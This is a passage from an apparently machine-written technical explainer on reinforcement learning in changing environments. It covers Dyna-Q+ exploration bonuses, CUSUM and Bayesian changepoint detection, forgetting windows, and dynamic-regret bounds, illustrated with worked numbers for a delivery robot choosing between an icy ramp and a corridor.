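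According to Denrell, the bias remains if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs, so a forgetting rule alone does not remove it. Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average across the problems their prior covers, but if payoffs and prior are both normal, more than half of the learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but a robot that has stopped using the ramp collects no new samples, and a ramp still in use may change again before the robot has crossed it enough times. The proofs assume a fixed payoff distribution, so they describe the asymmetry within one period of ice or thaw.

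### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

Sutton and Barto demonstrate both kinds of error with Dyna-Q, which learns from real steps and steps simulated in its model. They compare it with Dyna-Q+, a version that gets a bonus for trying actions it has not tried for a long time. Both agents start below a barrier and must reach a goal above it.

In the blocking maze, the agents first learn a short path around the right-hand end of the barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters close this path and open a longer one on the left. Both agents' models are now too favourable. The agents wander behind the barrier for a while and receive no reward, but both eventually find the new opening.

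In Sutton's original experiment, the agents took 10 planning steps for each real step, and Sutton averaged the results over 50 runs. Both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Old counts cannot explain this delay, because a single failed attempt corrects the model's entry for the blocked passage. The agent still has to lower the values of all the cells that used to lead to the goal, and then find an opening that is not in its model.

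A third agent, Dyna-AHC, earned almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps after the change. It also learned a model and planned with it, but it stored its policy separately from its values and had no exploration bonus. Encountering evidence of the change therefore does not guarantee recovery, which also depends on how the agent uses its corrected model to change its behaviour.

The shortcut maze starts with only a long path around the left-hand end of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens on the right, and the long one stays open. The agent's model now overestimates the length of the shortest path, and the agent can't discover this by following its usual route. Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut because its model still contained a wall where the opening was, and further planning only strengthened its preference for the left. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut and started to collect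 rewards faster. In Sutton's version, it was the only one of the three agents to find the shortcut.

Dyna-Q in the textbook also takes occasional random actions, but these are unlikely to produce a long detour. If an agent picks one of four directions at random on 10% of its steps, it has a 2.5% chance on each step of moving in any particular direction its policy would not choose. If the shortcut is five such moves from its usual route, the chance of making all five in a row is about one in 100 million. The delivery robot's problem is easier because a single choice at the junction takes it to the ramp. If it chose at random on 10% of deliveries, it would use the ramp on 5% of them and would probably notice the thaw within a few hundred deliveries.

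### The Dyna-Q+ bonus

For each state-action pair, Dyna-Q+ records τ, the number of time steps since the agent last tried that pair in the real environment. During planning, it uses the usual Dyna-Q update but replaces the simulated reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant.

An exploration bonus based on elapsed time grows while an action goes untried, because its outcome is increasingly likely to have changed, and returns to zero when the agent tries the action. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups this bonus with count-based bonuses, which shrink with every visit. After the environment changes, however, a count-based bonus stays small for an action the agent used to take often, no matter how long ago that was. R-MAX, for example, never again encourages the agent to explore an action that it has tried K times.

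Because the bonus enters the planning updates, it spreads through the table of values like any other reward. A move that has gone untested for a long time raises the values of the cells leading to it, so the agent can plan a long trip just to test it. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask readers to compare this with adding the bonus only when the agent selects an action. The bonus then affects only the choice among moves available in the current cell, so a distant untested passage does not attract the agent.

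Dyna-Q+ also includes actions it has never tried in its planning, whereas Dyna-Q leaves them out. It assumes that these actions earn no reward and leave the agent where it is, so their bonuses can spread too. This probably explains part of why Dyna-Q+ learned the first path faster than Dyna-Q in both mazes, before anything changed.

For the delivery robot, τ can count deliveries. If we ignore the tiny bonus for the route it has just used, the robot tests the other route when κ√τ exceeds the difference d between their estimated rewards, which happens every (d/κ)² deliveries. With κ = 0.5, a robot that estimates p at 0.8 values the ramp at 0, which is 5 less than the corridor, and tests it every 100 deliveries. If it estimates p at 0.6, the difference is 15 and the interval is 900 deliveries, so the bonus makes the robot test the worst-looking actions least often.

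If nothing changes and the estimates are correct, each test loses d on average. Dividing d by the interval between tests gives an average loss of κ²/d per delivery, which is 0.05 for the first robot and about 0.02 for the second. These losses are small, but they continue indefinitely. Sutton found that Dyna-Q+ earned rewards at a slightly lower rate than the other agents before the shortcut opened, and he concluded that it eventually does worse than plain Dyna-Q in a static environment.

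The right κ depends on how often the environment changes, which the agent does not know. Sutton suggested using a second learning process to adjust κ. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that the weight of such a bonus normally has to decrease over time according to a suitable schedule. This works if the agent only has to learn the environment once, but if the environment can still change, the agent eventually becomes as likely as Dyna-Q to miss new shortcuts.

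Testing an action also helps only if the result changes the model. In the mazes, one successful move through the new opening is enough, because the model stores the latest outcome. A table of counts changes much more slowly. Suppose the corridor was closed while the ramp was icy, so the robot had to cross 100 times and arrived 60 times. Adding its 95 arrivals in 100 crossings before the ice gives 155 arrivals in 200 crossings, an estimate of 0.775. After the thaw, the first test comes after about 156 deliveries, and one arrival raises the estimate by 0.001. Getting back to 0.9 takes about 500 crossings, or roughly 12,000 deliveries, because the robot makes most of those crossings one test at a time. Sutton and Barto raise this difficulty in another exercise, where they ask how Dyna-Q could handle random outcomes and why the obvious modification might do badly when the environment changes.

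### When a test can do harm

A wrong turn in a maze adds a few steps, but a test on an icy ramp can end in a fall. Since outcomes are random, one test is rarely enough to tell whether the ice has melted. If the robot makes four test crossings while the ramp is still icy, it falls 1.6 times on average. It also has a 13% chance of crossing safely all four times and wrongly concluding that the ice has melted.

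The formula for the bonus makes this worse. Because κ√τ has no upper limit, any action with a finite penalty eventually looks worth trying again. Suppose the robot has learned that driving down the stairs carries a penalty of 100. With κ = 0.5 and a corridor worth 5, the bonus makes up the difference after 44,100 deliveries. In a fleet of 100 robots that learn separately, one of them would drive down the stairs about every 441 deliveries per robot. The bonus depends only on elapsed time, which does not make the stairs any safer.

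Stairs that the robot has never tried are a more immediate danger. Dyna-Q+ assumes that an untried action earns nothing and leaves the robot at the junction, so in its model, taking the stairs only delays the next delivery by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this delay reduces the value of a delivery worth 5 by only 0.5. At κ = 0.5, the bonus exceeds this reduction after two deliveries, and the robot drives down the stairs.

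Lowering κ postpones such tests, but it also postpones harmless and useful ones, since the same constant applies to every action. *The many faces of optimism* describes a more flexible design, in which the agent learns one value function from real rewards and another from bonuses. The agent can then switch exploration off at once by setting the weight of the bonuses to zero, for example when it carries a fragile parcel. Its estimates of real reward also stay free of bonuses, whereas in Dyna-Q+ a high value may mean either a good route or a neglected one. Separating the value functions does not identify which actions are dangerous, so someone still has to decide where exploration is acceptable. Where possible, it is better to get the information without taking the risk, for example from a thermometer beside the ramp that could show that the ice has probably melted.

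### A statistical basis for re-testing

The square root in the Dyna-Q+ exploration bonus is a rule of thumb, not derived from a model of how environments change. Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, put such bonuses on a statistical basis. Dual control is the study of actions that both steer a system and provide information about it. Since exact Bayesian planning is generally intractable, they use an approximation based on certainty equivalence. Their method models the agent's uncertainty about the world statistically and uses that uncertainty to drive exploration. They tested it in mazes with movable barriers and compared it with Sutton's Dyna.

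*Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* (Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto, 2002) describes an agent that gradually forgets what it has learned about the dynamics and whose prior gives a high probability to barriers disappearing. An agent that has not checked a barrier for a long time therefore comes to believe that the way may be open, so it has a reason to check again.

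Ishii and colleagues use a similar model with a neutral prior. The agent estimates the probability that a barrier is present as

(nz + 1) / (n + 2),

where z is the share of tests in which the barrier was there, with more weight on recent tests, and n is the effective number of tests. Each test adds 1 to n, and at the end of each episode the agent multiplies n by a factor k of at most 1. Suppose the agent has just found the barrier in place ten times, so that n = 10 and z = 1, and k is 0.9. It puts the probability of a barrier at 0.92. Without further tests, this falls to 0.82 after ten episodes, 0.69 after 20 and 0.51 after 50. The old observations have then lost nearly all their influence, and the agent is about as uncertain as it was before the first test.

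Unlike κ√τ, this uncertainty is bounded, because the agent can at most return to complete ignorance. Whether that is enough to make it test an action depends on its prior. Suppose the delivery robot knows that p is 0.6 with ice and 0.95 without, and that the ramp was icy when it last crossed. If it assumes a 2% chance per delivery that the ice melts for good, the ramp's average reward overtakes the corridor's after 97 deliveries, and the robot goes back without any bonus. If it instead assumes that ice is as likely to form as to melt, the probability of a clear ramp never rises above one half. The ramp is then worth at most −1.25, and the robot returns only if its planner also includes the value of the information gained by crossing.

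## Checking predictions against outcomes during execution

Each time the delivery robot crosses the ramp, it can compare its prediction with what happened. Averaging the outcome into a long record changes the estimate only slightly, so a robot with 1,000 earlier crossings makes 167 more on the ice before it switches to the corridor. The robot can detect the change much sooner by separately tracking the mismatch between its predictions and recent outcomes and raising an alarm when the mismatch becomes too large.

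### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure of error for a model that predicts probabilities is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model estimates a 0.95 probability of arriving by the ramp, an arrival scores 0.05 and a fall scores 3.0.

For a numerical prediction, the agent can divide the error by the predicted standard deviation. If the robot predicts a slide of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, a slide of 19 cm is three standard deviations off. With a predicted standard deviation of 9 cm, the same slide is only one standard deviation off. In Singh's tests on a legged-robot model, the predicted standard deviations were far too small, which would make ordinary outcomes look like unusually large errors.

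World models with compressed internal states allow a comparison between distributions. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compare two distributions that DreamerV2 already calculates for the code of the current image: the encoder's, q, and the transition network's, p, which does not use the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

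KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/p(z)).

The KL divergence of the encoder's distribution over codes from the transition network's prediction is zero when the two distributions match. If the encoder gives a code a probability of 90% and the transition network gave it 1%, that code alone adds about 4 nats to the divergence.

The agent also needs a limit above which it treats a score as a sign of change, and a suitable limit for one environment may not suit another. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid setting one by hand. They calculate how far the encoder's distribution moves when they withhold the image, the memory or both, and they flag an observation if

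KL(without image) + KL(without memory) > KL(without both).

Early in training, this rule flags everything, because the model cannot yet predict anything. As the model improves, ordinary observations stop triggering it. A sudden change in the environment can trigger it again, such as lava appearing in a grid world or the cars in the Atari game Freeway becoming invisible. The evidence for the rule is mainly experimental, and the rule does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues advise against waiting for rewards to drop instead, because in a dangerous environment the drop may come too late.

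### Bad luck or a changed ramp

Even on a good ramp, the robot falls once in twenty crossings on average. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, show how much a single outcome should count as evidence of change. In their model, the environment changes with probability c before each observation, and its new properties come from the prior. They define the Bayes factor surprise S as the probability of the outcome under the prior divided by its probability under the current belief. The probability that a change has just occurred is then

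mS / (1 + mS), where m = c/(1 − c).

Suppose the robot has a uniform prior and has recorded 95 arrivals and five falls. It now gives another fall a probability of 6/102. Under the prior, the probability is 1/2, so S is 8.5. The probability that a new fall reflects a change in the ramp is 0.8% if the ramp changes once in 1,000 crossings on average, 8% if it changes once in 100, and 49% if it changes once in ten. The robot therefore cannot interpret a fall without some assumption about how often ramps change. A language-model agent faces the same difficulty when an outcome contradicts a written rule it follows.

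Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ε-WM* that a brief impact and a lasting change in a robot's dynamics may look similar at first, although only the lasting change needs a lasting correction. Their world model uses each prediction error to update both a fast correction, which shrinks by a fifth at every step, and a slow correction, which accumulates without decaying. It does this without raising an alarm. Ten steps after a bump, only about a tenth of the fast correction remains. If the robot has picked up a heavy object, the errors continue, so the slow correction keeps growing.

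### The CUSUM test

An agent can decide when to raise an alarm by adding up the evidence from several outcomes. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces this approach to industrial quality control. Shewhart's control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored earlier measurements, so they were slow to detect small changes. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead, in what became known as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test.

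For the ramp, the test has four parts:

1. The designer chooses a success probability for the ramp before the change, here 0.95, and one for after it, here 0.6.
2. After each crossing, the robot calculates the logarithm of the outcome's probability after the change divided by its probability before. A fall gives ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, and an arrival gives ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.46.
3. The robot adds this number to a running sum, which starts at zero. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero.
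4. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 4, a series of crossings on the ice might go as follows:

| Crossing | Outcome | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | Fall | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 3 | Arrival | −0.46 | 1.62 |
| 4 | Arrival | −0.46 | 1.16 |
| 5 | Fall | +2.08 | 3.24 |
| 6 | Arrival | −0.46 | 2.78 |
| 7 | Fall | +2.08 | 4.86 (alarm) |

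Before the change, a crossing adds 0.05 × 2.08 − 0.95 × 0.46 = −0.33 to the sum on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, a crossing adds 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.56 on average, and the sum grows. The 0.56 is the KL divergence between the outcome distributions after and before the change.

The floor at zero prevents good results from accumulating and offsetting later bad ones. Without it, 95 arrivals and five falls would bring the sum to −33, and the robot would have to cross the ice about 60 times before the sum returned to zero.

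Dividing the threshold by the average growth gives an approximate delay of 4/0.56, or about 7 crossings. The calculation relies on Wald's identity, by which the expected sum equals the average contribution times the expected number of observations. It ignores the floor and how far the last fall overshoots the threshold, but these errors nearly cancel on the ramp. In 7 crossings, the robot falls about three times and loses 105 compared with using the corridor. The delay is the same whether the robot has crossed 100 or 10,000 times before. With plain counting, it would fall about seven times in the first case and 667 in the second.

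### Delay against false alarms

With a threshold of 4, two falls in a row are enough for an alarm, and they sometimes happen on a good ramp. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay:

| Threshold | Average crossings on the ice before the alarm | Average crossings between false alarms on a good ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | about 335 |
| 8 | 14 | about 17,000 |

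At a threshold of 2, any fall triggers the alarm, so the robot cannot distinguish bad luck from change. As the threshold rises above 2, the delay grows roughly in proportion to it, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Lorden proved that a threshold of |ln α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. At a threshold of 4, this guarantees an average of at least 55 crossings between false alarms, a bound far below the ramp's average of 335.

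A false alarm also hurts performance. If the robot abandons a good ramp, it loses 2.5 on every delivery until it tries the ramp again.

CUSUM can detect changes that are too small to see in the raw data. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated observations whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

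Moustakides showed that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm rate under Lorden's definition of delay, which takes the worst case over the time of the change and the observations before it. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. The delivery robot may have a fairly good estimate of the old p, but it has to guess the new one.

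The test can miss a change if it was designed for the wrong value of p. Suppose p falls to 0.85 instead of 0.6. The ramp is then worth 2.5, so the robot should take the corridor. But with the contributions above, the sum shrinks by 0.08 per crossing on average, and the robot gets only occasional chance alarms. The same happens for any p above about 0.82. A test designed for a drop to 0.85 does respond, but needs about 57 crossings to reach a threshold of 4, because the outcome distributions before and after the drop are so similar.

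### Bayesian online changepoint detection

A Bayesian method can account for all possible values of the new p. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give the example of a robot navigating a building where someone may have closed a door or moved the furniture. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the latest change. Each run length has its own estimate, fitted only to the observations from that run. For the ramp, the algorithm would keep a separate Beta distribution for each possible time of the latest change.

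The algorithm also needs a hazard rate, the probability of a change at each step. If changes occur at random every 100 crossings on average, the hazard rate is 1/100. After each crossing, the robot updates its beliefs as follows:

1. It calculates how probable the outcome was under each run length's estimate and multiplies the run length's probability by this number.
2. It assigns 99% of the result to a run that is one crossing longer, and the remaining 1% to a new run of length zero.
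3. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It adds the outcome to the counts of every continuing run.

Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior and a record of 95 arrivals and five falls, with no earlier change. After one fall, the probability of a recent change is 8%, as in the calculation by Liakoni and colleagues. A second fall in a row raises it to 48%, and a third to 90%. After the three falls, the robot's estimate of p, averaged over all run lengths, has dropped from 0.94 to about 0.28. A plain count would still give 95/103, or 0.92.

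The new estimate is well below the true value of 0.6 because it depends mainly on three falls, and it will not improve while the robot uses the corridor.

Because the number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is negligible, such as 0.0001. The computation per step then depends on the typical time between changes instead of the length of the whole record. They applied the method to stock returns, coal-mining disasters and measurements from a well log like those used in the oil industry. In the well log, the estimated run length dropped to zero close to the visible jumps.

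The method uses a prior over the new p instead of the guess that CUSUM requires, but the designer still has to choose the hazard rate. The agent can also adjust its estimate before it is certain that anything has changed. If it needs a definite alarm, it can set a threshold on the probability of a recent change.

### CUSUM with neural models

In continuous control tasks, the agent usually doesn't know what the new dynamics will look like. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) extends CUSUM to this case with a method called MBCD. The agent trains a separate ensemble for each set of dynamics it has encountered. After every transition, it compares the transition's likelihood under each stored ensemble with its likelihood under the current one, and updates a sum for each stored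 ensemble. When an ensemble's sum passes the threshold, the agent switches to that ensemble.

Another sum covers dynamics that the agent has never encountered. Since no model of them exists, MBCD compares the current ensemble with a hypothetical model whose prediction is always wrong by δ standard deviations. In one dimension, if the current ensemble's error is d standard deviations, the contribution is

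(d² − δ²)/2.

With δ = 2, an error of one standard deviation subtracts 1.5, while an error of five adds 10.5.

Alegre and colleagues used a threshold of 100, which in theory gives a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. On the ramp, the sum would take about 180 crossings to reach this threshold. In simulations of the running robot Half-Cheetah, it did so within a few steps of a change, because each transition contains many measurements and squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. The false-alarm rate is unrealistic because the theory assumes that the models are known, whereas MBCD has to learn them. MBCD therefore waits until an ensemble's members agree sufficiently before it starts testing, and the agent cannot reliably detect a change during this warm-up period.

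The changes included faulty joints, a headwind and a new target speed. MBCD did not classify the headwind as new dynamics because the wind had little effect on the transitions, and the agent lost little reward by keeping its original model. In another test, the conditions changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. The agent performed almost as well as one that was given the best policy for each condition and an immediate signal whenever the condition changed.

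### A baseline that moves with learning

A world model's error can change even when the environment does not, because the model is still learning. An agent that compares this error with a fixed baseline may mistake its own learning for a change in the environment. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) therefore compares DreamerV3's dynamics loss with the loss's recent average. The agent already calculates this loss during training, as the KL divergence between the encoder's and the transition network's distributions.

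The detector takes one reading every 100 frames. It subtracts the average of 100 earlier readings, leaving out the most recent few, and divides by their standard deviation. The result z updates the sum:

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. Subtracting a slack of 0.5 from each reading keeps small fluctuations from building up. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations, each reading adds 2.5 to S, so the alarm goes off at the fourth reading, after about 400 frames.

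Yang tested the detector by doubling gravity for a simulated walker. In three runs with different random seeds, it fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. The agent then discarded most of its old data. Yang had also tried measuring the latent surprise on each new transition, but found it too weak and noisy to be a reliable trigger.

The three runs provide little evidence about false alarms. They all started from the same trained agent, and the detector took only a few hundred readings in each before gravity changed. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation would give about 19,000 readings between false alarms. But the readings are not independent, because the detector smooths them. Testing that rate would require far longer runs without a change in gravity.

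### Detection and retraining on a real car

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) tested a complete cycle of detection and retraining, including on a physical robot. Their DreamerV3 agent continually predicts the next 15 steps and later compares these predictions with what happened. It averages the prediction errors over the 15 steps and all the measured quantities, and separately averages the reward errors over the same steps. If either average moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the agent starts retraining its world model and policy.

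The agent keeps operating while it retrains, using only data collected after the alarm. It decides when to stop retraining by checking whether its rewards, prediction errors, and several internal training measures have stabilized.

In the first experiment, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walker. Over ten runs, the walker recovered within 10,000 steps on average, or two minutes of simulated time, but still tripped occasionally. In the second, they cut the speed of the three motors in one hind leg of a simulated ANYmal robot to a third. Over nine runs, its gait stabilized after about 5,000 steps on average, and the last run finished retraining 17,000 steps after the damage. They also show a failed run in which the measures never settled and the system stopped retraining without recovering.

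The third experiment moved an agent from a simulator to a one-tenth-scale model car. The agent's prediction errors rose immediately, and it drove jerkily and crashed. After about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, its driving had stabilized. It took about 40,000 steps to reach the rewards it had earned in simulation.

The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. Rewards fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun in corners, but the average prediction error barely changed. The error in the predicted turning rate rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors hid this increase. For example, if one of ten equally large errors triples, their average rises by only 20%. After retraining for about 10,000 steps, the car drove more slowly and stopped slipping.

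These experiments show that the cycle can work, but not how reliable the alarm is. Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate and no comparison with an agent that trains continuously. The three-standard-deviation rule applies to each reading separately, as on a Shewhart chart. If readings were normally distributed, 0.27% of them would fall outside the limits by chance. At the car's 20 steps per second, that would be one false alarm every 18 seconds on average, though they would cluster in practice because successive 15-step predictions overlap.

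Domberg and Schildbach also note that the robot has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. They suggest that a damaged inspection robot in a factory should perhaps relearn only enough to reach a safe place, while a rover on another planet may have to keep trying.

### Changes that the checks miss

None of these checks detects a change on a route the robot does not use, such as a thaw on the ramp after the robot has switched to the corridor. The robot could run a CUSUM test for the thaw, adding 0.46 for each arrival and subtracting 2.08 for each fall, but the sum would change only when the robot crossed the ramp. After the thaw, the sum would take about 12 crossings on average to reach a threshold of 4.

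A moving baseline can also hide slow drift. In Yang's detector, the baseline readings are about 55 readings old on average. If the loss rises steadily by less than one standard deviation every 110 readings, the current reading exceeds the baseline by less than the slack of 0.5. The sum then does not tend to grow, even if the loss eventually becomes very large. Yang leaves tests with gradual drift to future work. A fixed baseline would reveal the drift, but it could trigger alarms while the agent is still learning.

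An agent can pass every one-step check and still make poor long-range predictions. A one-step check always starts from the observed state, so it does not measure how errors compound in a rollout. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge their world model by its errors over several steps without new observations.

Suppose a robot's model predicts that each step will take it 1 mm further left than it actually goes on average, and its actual movement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 mm per step. No single error looks unusual, and a CUSUM test with a slack of half a standard deviation would not accumulate the bias. After 100 steps, the bias adds up to 10 cm, while the random variation has a standard deviation of only 5 cm. Comparing predictions 15 steps ahead, as Domberg and Schildbach do, helps only a little, because the bias is then 15 mm and the standard deviation is about 19 mm.

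## How much old experience to keep

An agent can also adapt to change without a detector by limiting how much old data its estimate uses. With plain counting, the longer the delivery robot's record, the longer it keeps using the ramp after it ices over. If the robot used only its last 20 crossings, this delay would stay short however long it had been working. Forgetting old data also handles slow drift, which a detector with a moving baseline can miss. However, an estimate based on 20 crossings is noisy, so the robot will sometimes abandon a good ramp.

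### Windows, forgetting factors and resets

A sliding window contains only the last W time steps. The estimate is the usual ratio of counts, taken within the window:

p̂(s′ | s, a) = N_W(s, a, s′) / N_W(s, a).

Exponential forgetting keeps all the data but gradually reduces its weight. After each trial of action a in state s, the agent multiplies the old counts by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and then adds the new outcome:

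N(s, a, s′) ← λN(s, a, s′) + x, where x is 1 if s′ followed and 0 otherwise.

Each outcome's estimated probability is again its share of the total weight. An outcome from k trials ago has weight λᵏ, and the total weight approaches 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 for λ = 0.95. Unlike with a window, the agent does not have to store individual outcomes.

With periodic resets, the agent deletes all its data every H steps. At step n, it counts only outcomes from step

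n₀ = H⌊(n − 1)/H⌋ + 1

onwards, where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 20, the estimate at step 47 uses steps 41 to 46.

An agent can measure the age of its experience in trials or in time, and the choice can affect whether it retries an action it has abandoned. If the robot keeps its last 20 ramp crossings, those crossings stay in its data once it switches to the corridor, and it never learns that the ice has melted. If it keeps the data from its last 20 deliveries instead, the old crossings eventually drop out. An optimistic planner then tries the ramp again, but a robot with a uniform prior estimates p at 1/2 and stays in the corridor.

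### Bias against variance

Suppose the robot's window holds 20 crossings. After m crossings on the ice, its expected estimate is 0.95 − 0.35m/20, which drops below 0.9 after three crossings. But on a good ramp, three or more falls in 20 crossings also bring the estimate below 0.9, and this happens in 7.5% of windows.

| Crossings in the window | Icy crossings before the expected estimate is below 0.9 | Chance that a given window is below 0.9 on a good ramp |
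|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 8 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 15 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 29 | 0.1% |

Choosing how much old experience to keep is a trade-off between bias and variance. A long window biases the transition estimates towards the old conditions after a change, while a short one makes them vary more by chance.

The robot reacts to actual falls, so the average delay differs from the one in the table. With a window of 20, the robot switches to the corridor after about six crossings on the ice. If the ramp stays good, the robot still abandons it after about 140 crossings on average. The CUSUM test with a threshold of 4 detects the ice about as quickly and gives a false alarm only about every 335 crossings, but its designer has to guess the success rate on ice.

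Exponential forgetting with λ = 0.905 gives the same variance as a window of 20. Its expected estimate falls below 0.9 after two icy crossings, compared with three for the window. But after 20 icy crossings, the old data still have 14% of the weight, while the window contains none of them.

Resetting the estimate every 100 crossings delays the switch no longer than a window of 100 does. But the estimate is unreliable just after each reset, so an early fall can make the robot give up on a good ramp. Scheduling resets by deliveries instead of by crossings makes the robot try an abandoned ramp again.

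The best window also depends on the speed of the drift. If p changes by d per crossing, the average over a window lags behind by about Wd/2, and the mean squared error is about

p(1 − p)/W + (Wd/2)².

The best window, W crossings, satisfies W³ = 2p(1 − p)/d², where d is the change in p per crossing. Near p = 0.95, the best window is about 46 crossings if p changes by 0.001 per crossing, and about 212 if it changes by 0.0001. The robot would need to know how fast the ramp is changing to choose between them.

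### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret compares an agent with the best policy at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σₜ (f*ₜ − fₜ(πₜ)).

Here fₜ(πₜ) is the expected reward of the agent's policy at time t, and f*ₜ is the highest expected reward of any policy at that time. Suppose the ramp is clear for 500 deliveries and icy for the next 500. A robot that always takes the corridor earns 5,000, which is more than it would earn by always taking the ramp, so it has no regret compared with the best fixed policy. Taking the ramp until the ice forms and the corridor afterwards would earn 6,250, so the robot's dynamic regret is 1,250.

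No agent can keep its dynamic regret low if the environment changes arbitrarily. Theorists therefore limit the total change with a variation budget, which for transitions is an upper limit on

Σₜ maxₛ,ₐ ‖pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁.

This sum increases by 0.7 whether p drops from 0.95 to 0.6 at once or falls gradually as the ramp wears down over 1,000 deliveries. The number of changes would be one in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

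Regret can be estimated roughly from the budget. If a total change of Δ is spread evenly over T steps, an estimate from a window of W steps has an error of about 1/√W from chance and WΔ/T from drift. The best W is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives a total regret of about Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). With Δ = 1 and a million steps, that is 10,000, or 0.01 per step. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, however, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) points out that the average regret per step can approach zero only if the changes die out quickly enough.

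### Why ordinary optimism fails under drift

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows that UCRL2, the optimistic planner for fixed environments, loses its usual guarantee when it is given a sliding window, which is the obvious way to adapt it to changing environments.

Their counterexample is equivalent to two rooms with two exits each. At any time, one exit in each room leads to the other room and the other exit is blocked. Suppose that the exits swap every 100 steps and the window covers 400 steps:

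1. For 100 steps, the robot tries exit A in room 1, which is blocked. At step 101, the exits swap and it gets through to room 2.
2. It tries exit B there until step 200, but this exit is now blocked.
3. The exits swap again just as the robot changes to exit C in room 2, so it stays stuck until the next swap lets it through at step 301.
4. Back in room 1, it tries exit D until step 400, but that one is blocked too.

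Exits A and C each worked once in 101 attempts, and exits B and D never worked. The window combines observations from different times, so the estimated model doesn't match the building as it was at any one time. In that model, leaving a room takes 101 steps on average, although at every moment one of the room's exits would have taken the robot out in a single step.

UCRL2's regret bound depends on the diameter of the environment, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The diameter is 1 in the real building and 101 in the estimated one. Optimism helps only partly, because even the most favourable model within the usual confidence limits has a diameter that grows at least like √(W/log W). A model that exaggerates how hard it is to leave a room also exaggerates the difference in value between the rooms, so small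 errors in the transition probabilities can have a large effect. The robot's choice of exits is very unlucky, so although the example shows that the guarantee fails, it doesn't show how often an agent would run into this problem.

Cheung and colleagues solve it with confidence widening. Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, estimates each row from the last W steps and considers all rows within an L1 distance of

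2√(2S ln(SAT/δ)/N) + η

of the estimate, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and N is the number of visits in the window. The extra η lets the planner consider models in which the exits work more often. If the current probabilities lie within the wider limits, the planner can use a model in which travel is as easy as it really is. If they don't, the environment must have changed by more than η within the window, which a limited budget allows only so often. The algorithm plans again at least every W steps, or earlier if its visits to some state-action pair have doubled.

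With W and η chosen to suit the budgets, the dynamic regret is at most about

D(B + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms, where D is the largest diameter and B is the sum of the budgets for rewards and transitions. The best window grows with √T and shrinks as B increases. If B is unknown, a second algorithm can choose W and η. It divides the run into blocks, tries a pair of values in each, and favours pairs that earned high rewards. Cheung and colleagues prove the same bound for this version.

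### Restarting without knowing how much will change

A fixed window is inefficient when changes are rare. A short window recovers quickly from a change but leaves the estimate noisy during long quiet periods. Over T steps with L periods of constant conditions, a window of W steps adds regret of about LW from slow recovery and T/√W from noise. The best choice of W gives a regret of about L^(1/3)T^(2/3), whereas an agent that restarted exactly when the environment changed could achieve about √(LT). For ten periods in a million steps, these formulas give about 21,500 for the window and 3,200 for the restarting agent. Wei and Luo (2021) note in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that previous methods with fixed restart intervals, windows or discount factors achieve the L^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate at best.

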